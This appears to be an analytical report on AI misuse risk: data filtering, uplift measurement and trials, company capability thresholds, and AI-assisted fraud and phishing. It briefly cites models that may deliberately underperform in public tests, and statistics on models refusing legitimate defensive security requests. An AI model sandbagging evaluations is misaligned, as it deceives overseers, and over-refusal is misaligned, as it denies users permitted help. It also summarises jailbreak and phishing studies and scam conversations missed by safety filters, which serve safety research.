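A narrow filter need not do much damage. In the protein models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11 percent of the collection. The widest removed 42 times as many entries but reduced the ability to predict viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much. Developers can therefore get much of the effect without discarding everything related to viruses, at least in models of that size. A wider filter made more of a difference in larger models.

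The provider of a hosted model can withhold dangerous knowledge from the public and still give researchers access to it, though this doesn't help a virologist who needs an open-weight model. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. O'Brien and colleagues note that, given the open-book result, a provider could instead connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. The company has also explored confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the weights.

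Filtering also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on the dual-use potential of alignment methods, argues that the tools that remove hazardous biology can equally remove historical events or viewpoints. If someone filters a public data set, other companies may train models on it without knowing what is missing. This is a good reason for developers to publish what their filters are meant to remove, but they have mostly not done so. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by several leading developers and found no precise account of what the developers had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked.

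Developers also differ in what they filter. OpenAI has said that it filtered the training data of an open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexually explicit material, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future work.

The case for filtering training data is strongest for open-weight models, particularly specialised biological ones, because their developers have few other lasting safeguards. The provider of a hosted model can instead restrict access to the same knowledge when people use the model, while keeping it available to those with a good reason to want it.

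### Keeping the data itself out of reach

If attackers need the removed data to retrain a filtered model, the difficulty of getting that data is part of the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues expected attackers to find good data harder to get than computing power. They noted that even the harmless WMDP benchmarks and their accompanying documents had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Much of the relevant biological data is already public, and nobody can withdraw it. So *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) focuses on data that laboratories have yet to produce. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. Each higher level would cover data more likely to teach a model how viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity, and would carry stricter controls. A researcher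 might need only a registered account at one level, and advance screening at the highest.

For the most sensitive data, researchers would work in what the proposal calls a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records, although not to train large AI models.

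Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that restricting data could badly harm science. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and an independent board to write clear rules. It would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as government-funded ones, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or the data would appear elsewhere.

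The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain the matching ability. In support, Bloomfield and colleagues cite the protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2, which both did poorly on viruses that their developers had left out of the training data. They also cite evidence against part of the assumption. The higher levels focus on laboratory measurements of what viruses do, but several models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If models can generalise that well from sequences, the levels would need revision.

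The protein study gives the proposal some support. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some viruses, the models' loss of ability was largely confined to the excluded families, which suggests that the models had not learned about those families from other viruses. The two papers share two authors, so this support is not entirely independent. The study also concerns existing public data, whereas the proposal covers only new data. Restricting new data could slow the growth of what future models learn about viruses, but it could not remove the data that anyone can already download.

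### Would filtering work for code?

None of these experiments filtered out material about computer attacks. Chen and colleagues tested their models on code and found no significant drop in performance, but they had removed material about weapons, which has little to do with programming.

In earlier experiments, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies that require no particular facts, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering would do little against fraud, because a deceptive email needs only ordinary persuasive writing.

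Computer security involves both specific knowledge and general understanding. A filter could remove documents that describe how a particular piece of malicious software works, though defenders use many of the same documents to decide what to repair. Finding a new flaw requires an understanding of how programs work and fail, which a model can learn from bug reports, fixes and ordinary code. Removing all of that would make the model bad at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

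Work on refusals shows how poorly wording separates attackers from defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without such words. The study tested finished models, but filtering training data with a word list would probably also discard defenders' material, because defenders use many of the same words as attackers.

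A filter that reads the context would do better than a word list because it could, for example, tell a computer virus from a biological one. But it could not remove the descriptions of software flaws that help attackers and keep the ones that help defenders, because the same text helps both. Missing facts are also easier to replace in computing than in biology, since an agent can look up the documentation, run a program and see what happens without a laboratory.

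Filtering could therefore remove some knowledge of specific attacks, but it would probably leave most of the skill. Rathi and Radford are otherwise optimistic about filtering, but they concede that it is hard to get right for dual-use information, where developers care less about what a model can do than about what it does for a particular user.

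## How is uplift measured, and when is it judged too great?

It is harder to measure how much a model helps a particular user than to test its knowledge, because the help also depends on the user. Researchers use benchmarks, experts who probe a model, tests of AI agents working alone, trials with human participants and records of real misuse. These methods differ greatly in cost, and even more in what researchers can prove with them.

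Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate three questions about a possible misuse: whether anyone could use the system for it, how well it would work, and whether people actually use it that way. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the others. A model that once gave a patient expert a dangerous answer may still be too unreliable to help a criminal, and a model may work very well for a misuse that no criminal has tried yet.

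### What each method can show

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, is cheap and easy to repeat, so it is good for comparing models. But no user takes part, so a high score on biology questions does not show whether a beginner could have found the answers in a textbook or could do anything with them. A low score can also mislead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may deliberately underperform in a public test and show stronger abilities after release.

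In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. A single success proves that the model can give such help. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercise usually stops once harmful text appears, without testing whether a user could act on it. Reports on red-teaming also rarely include what the same person could have done with a search engine.

A red team's failure to draw out a harmful ability is weaker evidence than a success, because a better prompt, an extra tool or another attempt might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They cite a paper in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. Testers can reduce this doubt by fine-tuning the model on the task, because a model that still fails after such training is unlikely to succeed without it. The choice of testers also matters,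 because employees know the system best but may have reasons to play down what they find, while outsiders often have to sign confidentiality agreements that could discourage them from speaking out.

Researchers can also give an agent a whole task, such as breaking into a practice computer, and see whether it succeeds. They need no volunteers and can run the test many times. If the agent succeeds, a user may need very little skill, but even an agent that fails could greatly help someone who can step in where it gets stuck.

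A randomized controlled trial randomly assigns people to work with or without a model. The two groups should be alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so a difference in their results too large to be luck is probably due to the model. This is the only one of the five methods that measures uplift directly, but it is slow and expensive, and the participants are not attackers.

Records of misuse involve real attackers, but Goldstein and Sastry warn that people who misuse models try to hide it, so the known cases may not be typical. The records also seldom show what an attacker would have achieved without the model, so they are better evidence of use than of uplift.

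NIST recommends starting with cheaper tests. If a model fails an automated test that is clearly easier than the real misuse, the developer may not need a trial. If the result is worrying or unclear, more precise and expensive tests follow. This order makes sense only if the testers have tried hard to make the model succeed, using better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and have allowed for attackers who may have more time.

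### Person alone, model alone, person with model

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study of harmful uplift include at least three conditions. In one, people work without AI, which gives the baseline. In another, the model does the task by itself. In the last, people work with the model as they would in real life. The uplift ratio compares the two conditions that involve people:

U = (performance of the person with the model) ÷ (performance of the person alone)

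A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. To find out whether the person contributes anything, Vaccaro and colleagues define a second measure, the synergy ratio:

S = (performance of the person with the model) ÷ (the better of person alone and model alone)

Suppose that 10 percent of people succeed at a task alone, the model alone succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts, and people with the model succeed 25 percent of the time. The uplift ratio is 2.5 (25/10), but the synergy ratio is only 0.83 (25/30). People gain a lot from the model but would succeed more often if they let it work alone. In a safety study, such a result suggests that 2.5 is an underestimate, because an attacker who learned to do this would succeed 30 percent of the time.

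The uplift ratio divides by zero when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone to do what they previously could not and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. This is reasonable when people truly could not do the task before, but zero successes in a small sample do not prove that. If none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. A single success among 20 people with the model would then make the ratio infinite, even though it could easily be luck.

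The ratio has other limits. If 40 percent of people succeed alone, it cannot exceed 2.5 even if everyone succeeds with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, but no model could produce one on a task that more than 20 percent of people already manage. The ratio also depends on how a quality scale is numbered. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 is a doubling, but if the graders had numbered the same scale from 1 to 11, the rise would be from 3 to 5, a ratio of 1.67. This casts doubt on Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that the ratio makes results comparable across different kinds of measurement, including quality scores. It is safer to report the results with and without the model alongside the ratio.

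### Safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Trials need proxy tasks too, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon or defraud a pensioner. A proxy may be a harmless version of the whole job, one step of it, or a different task that needs similar skills. NIST advises red teams to choose proxies at least as easy as the real harm, because a model that fails an easier task will probably fail at the real one. Success on an easier task is much weaker evidence that the model could do the real one.

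Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that a proxy works before relying on it. They propose describing tasks along several dimensions, calculating how similar the tasks are, and checking whether results on the proxy predict results on similar tasks. As an example of a minimum standard, they suggest that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks not used to fit the prediction. This is a modest standard, since almost three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The check can also use only tasks that are safe to run, so researchers must still judge whether the proxy predicts results on the dangerous task.

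A proxy also covers only one way of causing the harm. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies, one of whom warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

In a hypothetical trial, 10 of 100 people complete a proxy task without a model, and 15 of another 100 complete it with one. The uplift ratio is 1.5, and the difference is 5 percentage points. Either figure could be partly due to chance, because another 200 people would not have produced exactly the same results.

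The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 studies. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference varies by chance from one trial to the next, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

The interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about −4 to +14 points. As a ratio, it runs from about 0.7 to 3.2.

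Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The trial was too small to distinguish a model that slightly hinders people from one that more than doubles their success rate, so the result does not show that the model had no effect.

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. The table shows the same success rates in larger trials.

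| People in each group | Successes without and with the model | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Power if the true rates are 10% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 and 15 | −4.1 to +14.1 | 19% |
| 400 | 40 and 60 | +0.4 to +9.6 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100 and 150 | +2.1 to +7.9 | 92% |

With 100 people in each group, researchers would miss this hypothetical effect about four times out of five. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95 percent statistical power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Reaching that power in this example would take more than 1,100 people in each group.

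The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on the smallest effect researchers want to detect. Detecting a fivefold rise in success, from 10 to 50 percent, takes only about 30 people in each group. A company could therefore meet the 95 percent standard with a small trial and still learn almost nothing about whether its model raises success by half. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people might attempt the harm and how bad it would be.

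A non-significant result can still be consistent with an intolerable gain, so to claim that a model is safe, researchers need an equivalence test, which starts from a limit set in advance. If the limit is a gain of 10 points, the test checks whether the data rule out anything larger. (The full version also checks for a loss of more than 10 points, which matters less here.) The trial with 100 people in each group fails this test, because a gain of 12 points is well within its range of uncertainty. The trial with 400 people in each group passes. Its result is also statistically significant, so it would support the conclusion that the model helps, but by less than the limit.

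### What trials run into

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the 16 practitioners ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial that split 110 people into two equal groups would have about a 12 percent chance of detecting the invented effect. Besides sample size, trials of language models have problems that trials of pills mostly avoid.

Unlike a pill in a drug trial, a hosted model may change during a study. One interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Comparisons between participants become unreliable if they use different versions at the same time. If everyone switches to a new version together, the comparison may still be valid, but the result describes a changing product rather than a particular model.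 The practitioners proposed that providers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

People in the control group can cheat more easily than those in a drug trial, because experimental drugs are hard to obtain but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Cheating makes a model look safer than it is. If a fifth of the controls in the invented trial secretly used a model and benefited as much as the participants who were given one, the control group's expected success rate would rise from 10 to 11 percent, and the measured gain would shrink from 5 points to 4. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, monitor what they use, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that cheats admit it and the team can exclude their results. Paying participants for good results makes their motivation more realistic, but it also gives the controls a reason to cheat.

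Control participants who follow the rules still need some tools, and many tools now include AI. If researchers let the controls use last year's chatbot, they measure only what the new model adds to the old one. Banning AI means comparing the new model with a way of working that fewer and fewer people use. The practitioners wanted studies to state which option they chose and to use standard sets of permitted tools.

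Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee thought a complete novice might gain little from a model at first but much more after six months of practice. Researchers can give everyone introductory training, or measure participants' experience and balance it between the groups. Neither method can show how skilled users will be in two years, when the model may still be available. Another interviewee complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with a model today from how well they would do after several years of learning to use such tools.

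Uplift studies cannot hide the treatment from participants as drug trials can, because people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Researchers can still hide from the graders which results involved AI. Some of the measured uplift may come from participants' confidence in the chatbot, but removing that effect may not be desirable if attackers would feel the same confidence.

Of the 16 studies, nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Published reports can also leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. For sensitive studies, the practitioners suggested giving full details to a restricted group and a shorter account to everyone else. Only one of the 16 practitioners worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers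 run their own trials.

Trials can take months, so a company may have replaced the model before the results are ready. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting uplift for minor new versions from their scores. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift exceeds a limit. This would save a great deal of time, but it depends on having enough comparable trials, and the relationship between scores and uplift may not hold when a chatbot becomes an agent.

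### How a measurement becomes a decision

How much uplift is too much depends on a judgement about how severe the harm would be, how many people might attempt it and how beneficial the model is, so no trial can determine it. Several companies try to make this judgement in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

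OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. The extra monitoring would increase the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20 percent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

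The wording of a threshold determines which tests are relevant. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity concerns a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testing the agent alone can establish whether it has reached this level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testing for this uplift requires a comparison with people who lack the model. Another threshold concerns models that can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic's example of a baseline for this threshold is a world with only the best models of 2023, so the baseline stays the same when new models are released.

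Neither company's wording gives a number for uplift. Amazon has made the most explicit attempt to supply one. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500 people with limited relevant education, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Some participants had only a search engine, some had a model that Amazon had not yet released, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

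Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" if at least one of their measures rises by at least 10 percent of its range both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they revise an existing one. Both rises must also be statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

Researchers who test 20 measures at the 5 percent level can expect about one to look significant even if the model has no effect. The Bonferroni correction, which Gupta and colleagues use, guards against such false alarms by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of 20 measures is tested at the 0.25 percent level. At that level, the result of the invented trial with 400 people in each group would no longer be significant. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against relying on this correction in safety studies because it can cause real risks to be missed, and recommend reporting the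 results with and without it. Requiring both comparisons to be significant makes missing a real danger even more likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time.

Amazon's limit, a rise of 10 percent of the range, can also lead to a different verdict from the uplift ratio. If a model raised the graders' estimate of a plan's chance of success from 1 to 9 percent, the uplift ratio would be 9, but the 8-point rise would fall short of the limit. A rise from 40 to 55 percent would exceed the limit with a ratio of less than 1.4. The first change could matter more for a catastrophe that many people might attempt.

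The design also lacked a group that revised its plans on the second day without the model, so an improvement on that day could be partly due to the extra time. This does not affect the comparison between people who started with the model and those who started without it.

The model gave expert-level instructions often enough to meet the study's criterion in all four fields, but it crossed the main threshold only in the radiological one, which shows that the quality of a model's answers can be a poor predictor of uplift. In response, Amazon added safeguards to the model's training and content filter, then repeated the tests. The company released the model more widely only after it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

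NIST's voluntary draft guidance lets developers choose their own limits. It recommends that they leave a margin between the risk they estimate and the risk they are willing to accept, because attackers keep finding new ways to use a model after its release. The margin should be larger when the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. Such a margin partly addresses the practitioners' worry about users who improve with time, but nobody can say with much confidence how large it should be.

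Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, all three laws built on AI companies' voluntary frameworks. The legal and voluntary rules still differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, explains that OpenAI's voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the laws' computing-power thresholds.

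### Should companies measure risk against their competitors?

A company that finds its model gives attackers a lot of help might still argue that releasing it changes little, because a competitor's model already gives the same help. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and GovAI found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors.

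OpenAI's clause allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

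The case for such clauses is that safeguards take money and time, and some hinder legitimate users. If attackers can easily switch to an equally good unguarded model, the stricter company takes on these burdens and protects hardly anyone. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

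GovAI's main objection is practical. A company that wants to lower its safeguards has to know how capable the other model is, how good the other company's safeguards are, and what would happen if it lowered its own. Companies struggle to judge capability even in their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Competitors publish incomplete information, and a company under commercial pressure may too readily believe that a competitor is careless.

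The argument also depends on attackers knowing about the unguarded model and being able to switch to it easily. If only a tenth of them know about it, a famous company that drops its safeguards may help the other nine tenths. GovAI also notes that attackers can combine models with different strengths, so a second unguarded model may help them even when the first is equally capable overall.

There is also a logical difficulty, clearest in Meta's February 2025 framework, which counted a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. The harm would still be possible if either model were removed, so neither is critical, although together they made the harm possible. GovAI compares this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have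 been enough. Some courts would hold all five mines liable, even though no single one made the difference.

Comparing a model with competitors' models is a fair way to decide whether a particular safeguard would still prevent anything, but a bad way to describe how dangerous the model is, because it would look safer whenever another company behaved worse. Anthropic's current policy partly separates these uses. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. But Anthropic itself judges what its competitors' models can do, and it requires an outside review of the report only in certain cases.

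GovAI reads the EU's code of practice as allowing a company to compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how well to secure it, for example against theft. This makes sense, because guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can download equally capable ones. It is less clear whether a company may use the same comparison to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

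## How much cheaper have scams, propaganda and abusive images become?

A fraudster who uses email has to write a message, get it to somebody and persuade that person to act on it. Models make the writing cheaper, but the saving on the whole fraud depends on the other two steps. Suppose that making a message costs m, delivering it costs d, and a fraction p of recipients do what the sender wants. The average cost of one success is

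(m + d) ÷ p

In a hypothetical scam, each message costs $2 to write and 50 cents to deliver, and one recipient in 100 pays, so each success costs $250. If a model wrote the messages for free, that would fall to $50. A propagandist with the same response rate who spends $2 on writing and $20 on reaching each reader would also save $200 per success, but that is only about 9% of the original $2,200. A model could also make messages more convincing, and doubling the response rate would halve the cost per success for both. Sexual images made without consent are different because making the image is most of the attack.

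### What chatbots tell would-be fraudsters

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how much chatbots could help criminals commit fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two questions for each stage. Police and policy specialists checked that the scenarios were realistic. The researchers then varied the model, the type of criminal and the wording to produce 1,674 conversations of 12 questions each, for a total of 20,088 tests across 14 models.

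Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measured whether an answer contained material a criminal could use directly, and information access measured how far the answer went beyond what a basic web search would find.

| Grade | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2: a refusal, or only generic information | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 3: a draft that needs work, or information organised better than manual research would manage | 5.9% | 25.0% |
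| 4 or more: ready-to-use material, or detailed guidance | 5.6% | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited help, which is fair for actionability. But on the other scale, almost a third of answers scored 3 or more, which means they would have saved a criminal at least some research time. How much time is uncertain, because the specialists judged what a web search would probably have found without running one.

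How readily a model complied mattered more than how capable it was. On questions that sounded harmless, a small open-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, fine-tuned to remove its refusals, had the highest average actionability score, 3.26. Anthropic's much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.45. The two models without refusals gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of their answers, four times the overall rate.

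The AI Security Institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the most helpful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures suggest that these answers came from a wider range of models. The two models without refusals appear to account for only about one in 15 tests. If so, they supplied roughly a quarter of the ready-to-use answers. Mistral Medium, whose safeguards had not been removed, had the highest average for information access.

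The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The team set its questions in advance, whereas a real criminal would follow up on a useful answer. It also tried only simple ways of getting past refusals. The tests covered only text, and no potential victims saw it.

### What recipients do with the messages

Phishing experiments test the later step, when someone receives a message and decides whether to trust it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran the best-known one, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and recorded who clicked on a link.

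| Who wrote the email | How closely it fitted the recipient | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, lightly edited | Slightly | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, suited to students and researchers | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| AI with human help | A separate email for each person | 56% |

The model's phishing emails are clicked 4.5 times as often as ordinary phishing emails and just as often as an expert's. The uplift ratio therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who could only have copied an old scam email gets many more clicks by using the model, while an expert can only save time.

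With about 25 people in each group, the AI emails' advantage over ordinary phishing is too large to be luck, although it could be anywhere from about 19 to 65 percentage points. The tie with the experts is much less certain. In a larger trial, the AI emails could have done about 28 points better or worse than the experts' emails.

The experiment also left out part of the work of delivering spam. Email programs blocked the spam that the team first chose for the ordinary group, so the team edited it until it got through. The 12 percent click rate therefore covers only people whose filters had let the message in. Clicking led only to a survey, whereas a fraudster would still need to get a password or a payment.

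Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but only with large audiences and once the attacker has recovered the cost of building the tool. In a hypothetical example, an expert spends $10 of time on each personal email, while an automated tool costs $5,000 to build and 10 cents per email to run. The tool becomes cheaper than the expert after about 500 emails. Including the cost of building it, each email costs about $50 if the tool sends 100 and 15 cents if it sends 100,000.

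The experts in the experiment, however, wrote a single email for 25 people with similar interests, and it worked as well as the tailored ones. If that email cost $10 to write, it would cost 40 cents per recipient. An attacker whose targets have similar interests may save little by using AI. The saving is large when the targets have little in common, because one email would not suit them all.

Click rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because they depend on the theme of the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing, describes a 2017 experiment on 7,225 American undergraduates that involved no generative AI. On average 13.3 percent clicked, but one theme reached 37.3 percent, nearly three times the average.

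Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. The emails deceived 11 percent of them, or about 12 people. This shows that cheap AI-written emails can deceive people in a group that fraudsters often target, but the study does not measure uplift because models wrote all the emails.

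Other studies rely on people's ratings of messages. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. But people rating emails for a study know that something may be wrong with them, and their ratings don't show whether they would click. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey study of workplace phishing, describes as mixed the earlier evidence on how convincing AI-written messages are, and notes that cheaper messages are not necessarily convincing.

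### Scams that take weeks

A phishing email is short, so a model can save only a limited amount of work on it. But in a romance scam, somebody has to keep up a friendly conversation with the victim for weeks or months. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal groups run these scams. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part.

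In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent made first contact with victims or built their trust, usually by following scripts. Senior staff took over to get the money. Gressel and colleagues think the scripted work is easy to automate. The interviews showed that the groups were already using language models widely, for example to translate.

If a model took over all the scripted work, the division could run the same number of scams with about 40 people. The money saved would be harder to estimate, because the groups pay coerced workers little but also have to house and guard them, and a large compound attracts police raids. The remaining staff could become the new bottleneck, since the same few people would have to handle every victim at the end, even if the model won the trust of ten times as many.

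Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model can build trust. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI agent. At the end, 46 percent (about ten people) did what the agent asked, and 18 percent (about four) did what the human asked. Participants also reported more trust in the agent. The study is small, and agreeing to a new acquaintance's request is much less risky than handing over one's savings. But a fraudster would gain even from an agent that did somewhat worse than a person, because one computer can hold thousands of conversations at once.

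At least one group has tried this on real victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and staff who manually typed requests into ChatGPT.

### Why the fraud tests and the phishing trials can both be right

The institute's evaluation suggests little uplift and the trials suggest a good deal, but they measure different things. Mai and colleagues asked what a model adds to a criminal's knowledge, which is not much for a romance scam because the basic workings are no secret. Heiding and Gressel and their colleagues measured whether a model can do the work, which is mostly writing and chatting. A person who knows how a scam works still has to write to hundreds of people, and a model can save nearly all of that time without supplying any new information.

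The grading doesn't measure this saving because it scores each answer separately. Each of ten thousand adequate emails would get the same modest grade as a single one, although together they would be far more valuable to a criminal.

Safeguards are also worse at stopping a model from writing scam messages than at stopping it from giving advice on fraud. A question about how to commit fraud is easy to recognise, but a request for a warm reply to a lonely person looks like what millions of ordinary users ask for. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. The institute's high refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would refuse to write the messages themselves if the user never mentioned a crime.

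### What victims report losing

In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time. Victims filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of $893 million. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), these scams involved cloned voices, videos imitating public figures or relatives, and fake profiles and identity documents. The total covers all of these methods, not just voice and video impersonation. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts older people's share of the loss at $352 million and mentions calls in which scammers use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble.

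The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the news site PPC Land. Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2 percent of the total and 4.3 percent of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints. This difference doesn't show that AI increases losses, because $632 million of the $893 million lost in complaints that mentioned AI came from investment scams, which tend to be expensive for victims whether or not the fraudster uses AI.

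The FBI says its figures for AI-assisted fraud may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims can report only what they notice. Someone may recognise a cloned voice once the real relative calls, but a well-written email gives no sign that a model wrote it. A brochure by the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, reports that businesses lost $3 billion to email fraud and that romance scams took $929 million. Many of these scams probably used model-written messages that victims didn't recognise. Victims may also blame AI wrongly, for example when a convincing voice belonged to a skilled human impersonator.

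Some of these victims would have lost money to the same criminals without AI. Total losses rose by 26 percent in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, and all of them were new that year, they would explain only about a fifth of the rise. Based on the official figures, most of the growth in online fraud has other causes, unless the undercount is very large.

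### Propaganda still needs an audience

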